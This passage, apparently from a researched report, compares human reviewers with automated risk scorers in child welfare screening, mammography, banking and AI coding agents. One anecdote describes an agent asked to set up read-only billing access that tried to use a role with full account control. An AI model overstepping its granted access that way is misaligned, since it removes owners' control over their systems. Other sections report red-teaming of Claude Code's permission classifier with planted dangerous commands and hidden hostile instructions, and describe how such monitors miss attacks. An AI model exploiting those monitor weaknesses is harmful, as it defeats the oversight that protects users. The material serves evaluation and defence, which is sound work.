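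In the revision, the odds of an investigation were 1.7 times as high for calls with understated scores as for correctly scored calls with the same correct score. Successful correction can't fully explain this, because screeners who corrected completely for the fault would treat both kinds of call alike. The likely reason is that a query can wrongly return zero only for a family with something on record, and these families may have been in more danger than even their correct scores indicated. Among investigated calls, the odds that the county would offer services or reopen an old case were about 2.8 times as high for those with understated scores.

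The study is therefore good evidence that staff did not follow low scores blindly, but it can't show how many dangerous calls they would have caught if the fault had affected families at random.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, looked at 14,475 calls from December 2016 to July 2018 and adjusted for many more details of each call, including the ages of the people involved and the specific allegations. Among calls with the same displayed score, staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was right. Without those adjustments, the gap was 27 points, so the recorded details account for much of it. When the score was too high, staff were less likely to investigate by under 4 points. They seem to have been much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high.

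Judges have shown the opposite pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. The two groups may differ because reviewers look hardest for the errors they most want to avoid. A hotline screener fears leaving a child in danger, while a judge may worry more about an excessive sentence. If so, an organisation can't assume that reviewers who catch misses will also catch false alarms.

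Many Allegheny screeners had done the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether this experience had helped them. Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear sign that it had. On calls without a flag, experienced, newer and temporary staff all responded to understated scores by 14 or 15 points. Overall, newer staff followed the score slightly more closely.

The fault lasted until February 2019. For two and a half years, screeners made up for it in individual cases without knowing it existed. Their good decisions did not lead to a repair, perhaps because each screener saw only an occasional score that seemed too low. If the county had collected screeners' reasons for disagreeing with the tool, someone might have noticed sooner that families with long records were getting surprisingly low scores.

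### Case meetings in Douglas County

The Allegheny data record screeners' decisions but not their reasoning. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly chose which teams could see scores from a new risk tool. The researchers obtained usable recordings of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports.

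Teams spent about 12 minutes on a report. They first read the family's history, then the new report, and then discussed what to do. Teams with access to the tool opened the score only after this discussion and were supposed to take it into account in the final decision. Like Allegheny's current score, this one ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the risk of removal within two years. The model used 460 items from child welfare and public benefits records, but nothing from the new report.

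Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and dismissed those in the middle. One described a 12 as "a very neutral number", and another called middling scores useless. Part of the problem was that they misread the scale. One team that was unsure about a family took the family's score of 8 as a sign that the prediction was uncertain too, when in fact every score below 9 meant a less than 5% chance of removal. The screen displayed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the scores.

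When a score matched a team's decision, nobody questioned it. When it differed, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool and kept to their decision. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. In one case, a child had been hurt in an altercation with their mother. A caseworker correctly said that the score would probably have been 1 if the family had no history, because the tool had no data on the injury. On other occasions, caseworkers attributed a score to a parent's criminal record, which the tool did not use.

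Only two decisions changed after a team saw the score, both towards more scrutiny. In one, the team had planned not to investigate an unclear report of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a caseworker to argue that they couldn't rule out abuse. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to contact colleagues who were already looking into an earlier report on the same child. A larger trial of the same tool, which Eiermann and colleagues summarise, also found that access to scores made caseworkers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports.

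The transcripts don't establish whether these caseworkers suffered from algorithm aversion. They record the teams' decisions but not what later happened to the children, so nobody can say how many of the rejected scores were right. The teams were also new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them. The transcripts do show a weakness in how teams used the tool. When a team and a score both underestimated the danger to a child, the team felt reassured by the low score and ended the discussion.

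Another field experiment, with hundreds of child protection workers, had a more favourable result. Grimon and Mills (2025) report in *Better Together?* that human oversight of a risk score improved both efficiency and equity. Results from one county's tool and routines may therefore not apply to another's.

### A dangerous command among many harmless ones

Programmers who approve an AI agent's commands work very differently from caseworkers. They answer each permission prompt with a quick yes or no, and another soon follows. Anthropic published a test of this kind of review in August 2026, when it was making its permission classifier the default in place of the prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded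 whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

Anthropic reports that testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. These figures imply that both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

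| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone caught 89.0% of the commands. If a tester's refusal had also stopped a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Having a person check every decision would therefore have prevented about one in 19 of the classifier's misses.

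The testers added little because they caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an even smaller share of those the classifier missed. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred such studies, so some commands were probably hard for both. The correlation between the two sets of misses is still low, at 0.09 by the joint miss formula, but the testers missed too many commands for this to help much. Even catching 16 would have raised detection only to 90.5%.

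Catches like those six would take a great deal of reading in ordinary work. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a person with the testers' detection rates would have to read about 175,000 commands to stop one that the classifier had allowed.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject about 3% of permission prompts in normal use. Someone who rejected 3% of prompts at random would block about 3% of the dangerous ones, which is only slightly worse than the testers did late in long sessions.

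### What the tester study can't show

Anthropic designed the study, owns the classifier and used the result to justify a change to its product. The testers were not working on their own code, knew that someone was evaluating them, and had nothing to lose if they approved a bad command. A programmer whose own database was at risk might pay more attention. But many real users have turned prompts off, so they see fewer than the testers did. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either run Claude Code without permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

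The study measured habitual approval, not careful review. No group of testers saw only a few commands, had time to investigate them, or was trained in what to look for. The classifier also had a relatively easy task, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. On the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues used, a version of the classifier missed most of the harmful actions it examined.

The testers judged the agent's commands without seeing any of the classifier's scores, so the study compares people with a scorer and provides little evidence about how well people check one. A programmer who knew that the classifier had approved a command would probably look at it less closely, and might catch fewer than 6 of the classifier's 116 misses.

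Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each one for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The sessions came from real projects, so they usefully supplement the tester study. But users had chosen between manual approval and the classifier, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the rate of harm across all sessions can't be inferred from flagged ones. Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

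### Judging before or after seeing the score

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission and errors of commission. A reviewer makes an error of omission by overlooking a problem the system did not flag, like a pilot who relies on cockpit alerts and stops looking for other signs of trouble. An error of commission is acting on a false flag despite evidence against it, for instance by ordering an unnecessary medical test. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on automated advice, while having to answer to others for a decision made them rely on it less.

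One proposed remedy is for reviewers to make their own judgement before they see the score. This keeps the score from influencing what they notice, but it can make them defend a decision they have already made. Douglas County used this order, and teams there hardly ever changed their decisions after seeing the score. Allegheny's screeners saw the score after entering the details of the call but before making a recommendation. After the county introduced the tool, staff investigated 77% of the calls that should have had a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%.

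The comparison doesn't prove that the order caused the difference, because Allegheny, unlike Douglas County, also flagged its highest scores and required a supervisor's approval to reject them. Experiments on asking for a judgement first have had mixed results, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues.

A simpler reason for reviewers to record their judgement before seeing the score is that an organisation can then compare both verdicts on each case with what happened later, and measure how often the reviewer and the scorer make the same mistake. If reviewers see the score first, their verdicts already contain some of its errors.

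### Who settles a disagreement

An organisation that pays for both a risk score and a human review uses only one of them if its reviewers always keep to their first decision or always defer to the score.

Allegheny's rule sent a disagreement to a supervisor only when the screener wanted to reject a call that the tool had scored very high. This makes sense if misses are the main concern, but it gives no protection when the screener and the tool both underestimate the danger, or when the score is moderately too low. It also makes it harder to reject a false flag than to correct a missing flag, which may be why staff were more likely to investigate the 41 mistakenly flagged calls.

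An adjudicator needs some way to tell which side of a disagreement is right. Someone who only rereads the same file may prefer the more familiar opinion, as arbitrators in breast screening did when they overruled an AI system on women who turned out to have cancer. A supervisor who can telephone a child's school, or a programmer who can run a command on a copy of a database, can get evidence that neither side had. Gathering this evidence takes time, so it is practical only if disagreements are fairly rare or a rule picks out the most serious ones.

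### Letting the score decide how many people look

A score can also determine how much human attention a case gets, without making the decision itself. The strongest test of this approach is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

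The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, even when the score was low.

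| | AI-supported reading | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 29% more | – |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% less | – |

The first and last rows come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is none. They are the trial's closest measure of missed cancers. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates, and the medical reference service epocrates gives the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

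The headline figure of 12% fewer interval cancers could easily be due to chance. With about 53,000 women in each group, the two rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The trial was designed to show that the new arrangement was not meaningfully worse than two readers, and it did. Reports of fewer aggressive and fewer large tumours among the interval cancers are promising, but they are based on even smaller numbers.

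Most of the extra cancers found with AI support would not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Radiologists in the control group found 73.8% of all the cancers that came to light, or about 262, at screening. The 29% increase would bring that to about 338, so the AI-supported group had roughly 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer found afterwards. Finding some of the extra cancers early may save lives, while others might never have harmed the woman. The calculated detection rate rises to about 80% in either case, because every additional cancer found counts as a success.

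Even so, the trial is good evidence that a score can save a large amount of expert time without a detectable increase in missed cancers. It compared two complete arrangements, so it can't separate the effect of allocating readers from any other help the AI system gave them. The result also depends on every woman having at least one reader, so it would not justify a safeguard that lets low-scoring commands through without further checks.

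### What separates the successes from the failures

In their review of the research, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people with algorithmic advice often decide no better than people without it, and still predict less accurately than the algorithm alone. People did better at the hotline and in the mammography trial, and four differences between the settings could explain why.

| | Allegheny hotline | Claude Code prompts | Mammography in MASAI |
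|---|---|---|---|
| Outside information | The call and the correct records | The user's own intentions | Little, since reader and AI see the same image |
| Attention per case | 25 to 35 minutes for a call | One click, up to hundreds of times a day | A specialist's reading |
| How common harm is | About a third of investigations lead to services or a reopened case | Rare | About 7 cancers per 1,000 women |
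| Feedback | Partial | Usually none | Cancers diagnosed later |

The most direct evidence suggests that reviewers catch wrong scores when they have information the tool lacks. Allegheny's screeners could correct the tool because they had access to facts it had failed to retrieve. Cheng and Chouldechova describe an experiment in which online workers saw a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. The workers predicted less accurately than the score alone and couldn't tell how accurate the score was. They lacked the context and experience of court officials, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

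A programmer knows better than any classifier what she asked the agent to do, which Anthropic's classifier tends to misjudge, but she never applies that knowledge if she approves each command in a second. The decline from 17% to 5% over long sessions suggests that the number of prompts matters. Users also respond differently to larger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections must reflect a preference for a different approach rather than the discovery of a danger, but they show that users read the plans. An organisation might therefore get more from one careful review of a plan than from a hundred approvals of single commands. Article 14 gives overseers the legal power to overrule a score, but that power has little value to someone who has to use it hundreds of times a day.

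Careful review seems less worthwhile when harm is rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a programmer sees 200 prompts a day, she will meet a dangerous one about once a working week. Reading the others carefully only delays her work. People can still catch rare harm, though. Cancer appears in fewer than one mammogram in 100, yet two radiologists found nearly three-quarters of the cancers in MASAI's control group. But radiologists are specialists whose whole task is to look for cancer, whereas a programmer who sees a permission prompt is trying to finish something else. None of these studies varied the frequency of harm on its own, so its effect remains uncertain.

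The argument for feedback also rests mainly on reasoning. When a woman develops cancer after being screened, the screening programme can re-examine her mammogram to see whether the readers should have spotted it. Allegheny's staff can learn what investigators found only for the calls they accepted. A programmer who approves a command that quietly leaks a password may never find out. An organisation could create feedback by occasionally planting a wrong score, or a harmless imitation of a dangerous command, and then telling reviewers whether they caught it. Anthropic planted cases in its experiment to measure detection, but did not test whether telling people about their misses would help them catch later ones.

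## Whether repairing the first scorer does more than adding another

Repairing a scorer can correct many errors at once. Allegheny's screeners spent two and a half years compensating for a faulty database query call by call, when correcting the query would have fixed every score. But most repairs address only one kind of error. Rescaling a guard model's confidence makes its probabilities more accurate but doesn't remove its mistakes. Refitting can remove mistakes if developers know about them and have the right answers. Leaving some cases undecided, known as abstention, helps only if someone else can decide them. When mistakes remain, an organisation can still limit the harm each one does.

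### Rescaling confidence

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair for overconfidence. The developer divides the numbers that a guard model gives to "safe" and "unsafe", called logits, by a constant T, the temperature. If "unsafe" leads by d, the probability of harm becomes

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

When T is above 1, every probability moves towards 0.5. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on cases held out of training. Suppose verdicts with a lead of 3 have a confidence of 0.95 but are right only 82% of the time. Setting T = 2 lowers their confidence to 0.82.

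| Lead of "unsafe" (d) | Probability of harm, T = 1 | Probability of harm, T = 2 | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.971 | Unsafe |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.818 | Unsafe |
| 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.550 | Unsafe |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.378 | Safe |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.076 | Safe |

Dividing d by a positive number keeps the cases in the same order and can't change d's sign, so no case crosses 0.5. The guard makes the same mistakes as before, but its scores are closer to 0.5.

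Verdicts can change at other thresholds. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule sets the threshold at 0.05. The score in the bottom row is below that before scaling and above it afterwards, so the guard now flags the case. Lowering the threshold on the original scores to about 0.003 would have had the same effect, but finding that number would have required comparing the scores with outcomes.

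Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested the method on six general-purpose language models acting as content moderators. Each judged about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured calibration on the other half. Expected calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and no verdict changed. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 85% of harmless items, and no temperature could change that. A version of the same model retrained to reason before answering flagged 17% of them, but it missed 21% of harmful items, compared with 8% for the original.

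These results are close to a best case, because both halves came from the same benchmarks. *UniGuard* tested a guard on three benchmarks whose formats differed from its training data. The guard's average calibration error was 30% without correction and 18% with a temperature fitted on the old formats. Scaling can also make a good scorer slightly worse. In an image analysis test, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that scaling raised the error from 3.5% to 4.3%. Cavus found a similar effect with small sets of loan applicants.

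*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out that with three or more possible verdicts, a temperature can change which cases look most doubtful. Suppose a guard's chosen label leads one rival by 1.2 in the first case, with the third label out of contention, and leads both rivals by 2 in the second. The confidence is 0.77 in the first case and 0.79 in the second. With T = 2, these values fall to 0.65 and 0.58, so the second case becomes more doubtful than the first.

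A temperature also can't correct scores that are too high for everyone, such as the pretrial tool's scores where reoffending is rare. Dividing everyone's odds by ten, as in the earlier example, subtracts 2.3 from every d. This keeps people in the same order but changes many verdicts, including at a threshold of 0.5.

### Refitting on newer or missed cases

To improve the ranking itself, developers have to change what the model learns, usually by refitting it on cases it handled badly or was not trained on. For example, hospitals adjusted Epic's second sepsis model using their own records.

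*UniGuard* addresses a common kind of distribution shift. Developers train most guards on single prompts or answers, but now also use them on long logs of an agent's actions. The researchers rewrote 1,000 public safety cases in other formats, such as a conversation, one agent's log or a log of several agents working together. They then trained a small guard, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, to treat versions of the same case alike. The table gives F1, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct.

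| Benchmark | Guard's task | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Judge an agent's log | 10% | 66% |
| PolicyGuardBench | Judge a log against a written policy | 4% | 65% |
| DynaBench | Judge an interaction against a written policy | 57% | 75% |

On ordinary prompts and answers, the guard's F1 fell by about a third of a point on average, so it kept nearly all of its earlier performance. The new training data were synthetic, though, and real logs may be messier.

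Refitting a scorer on a known kind of failure can fix that kind and do little for others. In a further experiment, the researchers added training cases built from PolicyGuardBench's own policies. F1 rose by another 5.5 points on that benchmark, but by less than half a point on the other two.

Refitting only on missed cases also makes harm look more common than it is, so scores tend to rise for harmless cases too. The scorer then catches more harmful cases, but lowering the threshold would have done the same. Developers should therefore compare the old and new versions at the same false alarm rate.

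### What outside testers changed in Claude Code

Developers can refit only on misses that someone has found. Apollo Research searched for misses in Claude Code's permission classifier during a two-week pilot, which led to the fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks along with recommendations, and withheld another set. Anthropic then hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

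Anthropic reports that the hardened classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. That 2% applies to a larger group, because the classifier was already catching most attacks. If it had originally missed 12% of 1,000 attacks, the repair would catch about 60 of those misses but introduce about 18 new ones. A developer who retested only the old misses would overlook the new ones.

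Since Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to the held-out attacks, the improvement probably extends beyond the examples it had seen. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the hardened version, so some of the gain could come from blocking more commands of every kind, although a lower threshold alone wouldn't explain the new misses.

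As a rough estimate from the joint miss formula, a second scorer could have reduced misses by about as much as the repair did. If it also missed 12% of attacks and a flag from either scorer blocked the command, the pair would miss 7% when the correlation between their misses was about 0.53. At 0.42, the average that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found among leading models on a different task, the pair would miss about 5.9%. However, the second scorer would also have added its own false alarms and had to examine every command that the first scorer allowed.

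Apollo improved the scorer without becoming a permanent second one, and users don't have to wait for Apollo to assess their commands. According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the company plans to repeat such campaigns periodically, for instance when a developer releases a new version. The paper also notes that giving a monitor more information makes it slower and more expensive, and exposes it to more text in which an attacker can hide instructions. Apollo sells a monitoring product and Anthropic published the results, so neither is a disinterested judge of the campaign's value.

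### Leaving doubtful cases undecided

Abstention changes which cases a scorer decides without making it better at any particular case. Coverage is the share of cases decided automatically, and selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. If a scorer decides 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. A person or another model has to decide the other 200.

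Setting aside cases the guard would have got wrong lowers its error rate on the rest, while choosing cases at random would leave the expected rate unchanged. The benefit therefore depends on how well the guard's confidence ranks cases by their likelihood of error. Hu summarises this with the average selective risk across all levels of coverage.

| Model | Error rate on all items | Expected calibration error | Average selective risk |
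|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32% | 13% | 25% |

OLMo is better calibrated, but Gemma is far more useful with a review queue, because abstention cuts Gemma's average error rate by about half and OLMo's by only about a quarter. Temperature scaling would not change either model's selective risk on yes-or-no decisions, because it keeps the cases in the same order of confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) argues that better abstention needs methods that change this order, and it lists ensembles, which combine several models, as one such method. Adding another scorer may therefore be the best way to improve how the first one ranks cases by confidence.

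#### A threshold that did not transfer

An abstention rule can fail under distribution shift because someone has to choose its confidence threshold using old cases. Besides training on several formats, *UniGuard* uses a calibration loss, which penalizes unjustified confidence during training. The loss compares the model's confidence on one version of a case with the probability the model gives to the correct answer on other versions. The penalty applies when confidence is more than 0.05 too high or too low, and it is half as large when confidence is too low.

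The researchers trained the guard with and without this loss. For each version, they chose a confidence threshold that gave at least 80% coverage on development data, then applied it to the three new benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Coverage without the loss | Coverage with the loss | F1 on decided cases without the loss | F1 on decided cases with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 73% | 88% | 75% |
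| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 78% | 80% | 67% |
| DynaBench | 41% | 76% | 85% | 82% |

A company with enough reviewers for 2,000 out of 10,000 cases would have had 5,800 to 6,600 to review without the loss, and about 2,200 to 2,700 with it. The version without the loss had a higher F1, but it decided far fewer cases, and probably the easier ones, so the higher score doesn't show that it judged better. The results also don't show that the loss helped the guard recognise its own mistakes. To test that, the researchers would have to compare both versions at the same coverage.

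The threshold failed here by sending too many cases to review. On other unfamiliar cases, a scorer may be confidently wrong and send too few to review, like the injection classifier that blocked legitimate commands with a confidence of 1.00. An operator could notice a drop in coverage and reset the threshold the same day, since counting undecided cases requires no labels. A rise in selective risk is much harder to notice, because someone has to find out which automatic decisions were wrong.

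### How banks test their models

Banks have long had people who didn't develop a model look for its faults. In the United States, the current guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued jointly in April. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed.

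Such experts normally validate a model before its first use. They examine its design and assumptions and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. Monitoring then continues as customers and markets change. If performance drifts, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. If a bank urgently needs a model that nobody has validated, it can limit the model's use or watch it more closely. The guidance also recommends assessing models together, because shared data or assumptions can make several fail at once.

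The 2011 guidance was more specific. The version issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, called for a review of each model at least once a year (OCC, 2011). If validators found serious faults, the bank was not to use the model, except under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them.

Two of the guidance's recommendations combine repair with other checks. The first was benchmarking, in which a bank compares a model's estimates with those of another model and investigates large differences. The other model helps to diagnose faults and doesn't decide cases, so even a model too slow for daily use is suitable. The guidance warned that close agreement between the two models could give false comfort. The second recommendation was to record when staff overrode a model and whether they were right to do so. If overrides were frequent or consistently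 improved the results, the model probably needed revision.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 2011 text and replaced it with guidance that sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a guard built on a language model. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now work out for themselves how to manage these systems.

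The regulator partly filled that gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend more on what could go wrong than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter control than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that the framework creates no new requirements. All these documents describe what regulators consider good practice, but they don't measure how many wrong scores it prevents.

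### Limiting what a wrong score can do

Making actions reversible can be as effective as improving a scorer. Suppose a guard misses 10% of an agent's mistaken deletions. If the system keeps deleted files for 30 days and users recover four-fifths of those they need, permanent losses fall as much as if the guard's miss rate fell to 2%. A scorer can also take reversibility into account. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code's classifier now receives information about what would be lost.

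Isolation is the better protection when harm can't be undone. For example, once a customer's records have left the company, deleting the agent's copy doesn't help. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. The classifier stopped it, but safety would not have depended on the classifier's verdict if the agent had been unable to grant that role.

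In decisions about people, an appeal can reverse a false alarm, but often only after it has done some harm, such as keeping a defendant in jail for three weeks. Appeals also rarely reveal misses, so a scorer refitted only on successful appeals would flag fewer people and probably miss more real risks.

### Finding faults that nobody knows about

The main weakness of repair is that developers need to know what is wrong with a scorer. In the earlier example, Scorer A misses 10 of the 100 harmful cases among 100,000. It clears 94,915 cases in all, so a reviewer who checked cleared cases at random would find about one miss in every 9,500.

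Scorer B can narrow the search for A's misses. If its errors are independent of A's, it flags 8 of the 10 misses and about 4,745 of the harmless cases that A cleared. A reviewer who checked only these flagged cases would find about one miss per 600 cases, 16 times the rate from checking A's cleared cases at random. If B caught only 3 of the 10, the reviewer would still find about one per 1,600. But if B missed everything that A missed, the reviewer would find none of them.

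A second scorer can therefore help developers repair the first, even if it never decides a live case. They could run it on a month of past cases, have people label the cases where the two scorers disagree, and refit the first scorer on those labels. The second scorer would then be less useful as a permanent check, because the first would catch some of the cases that only the second used to catch.

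There is little evidence on whether repairing the first scorer or adding another reduces mistakes more. Cunningham and colleagues did both in Anthropic's jailbreak defence, but their testers found too few serious vulnerabilities to compare the two. The repair was a single classifier for requests and answers. Even if it had changed nothing, testers would have had about a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer serious vulnerabilities when they tested it.

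A better agent can also make a check less important. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested coding agents on 72 scenarios with hidden hostile instructions, running each scenario ten times. Without extra safeguards, 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models on average, compared with 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding OpenAI's separate reviewing agent cut OpenAI's rate to 5.8%, still much higher than the rate for Anthropic's unguarded models. The comparison favours Anthropic in some ways, since Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer. The test also covered the agents and not their risk scorers, but it shows that an added check may not make up for a weakness in the system it protects.

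Disagreement between the scorers can't reveal a fault they share, so developers would still need other evidence to find errors like the one about asthma in the pneumonia records.
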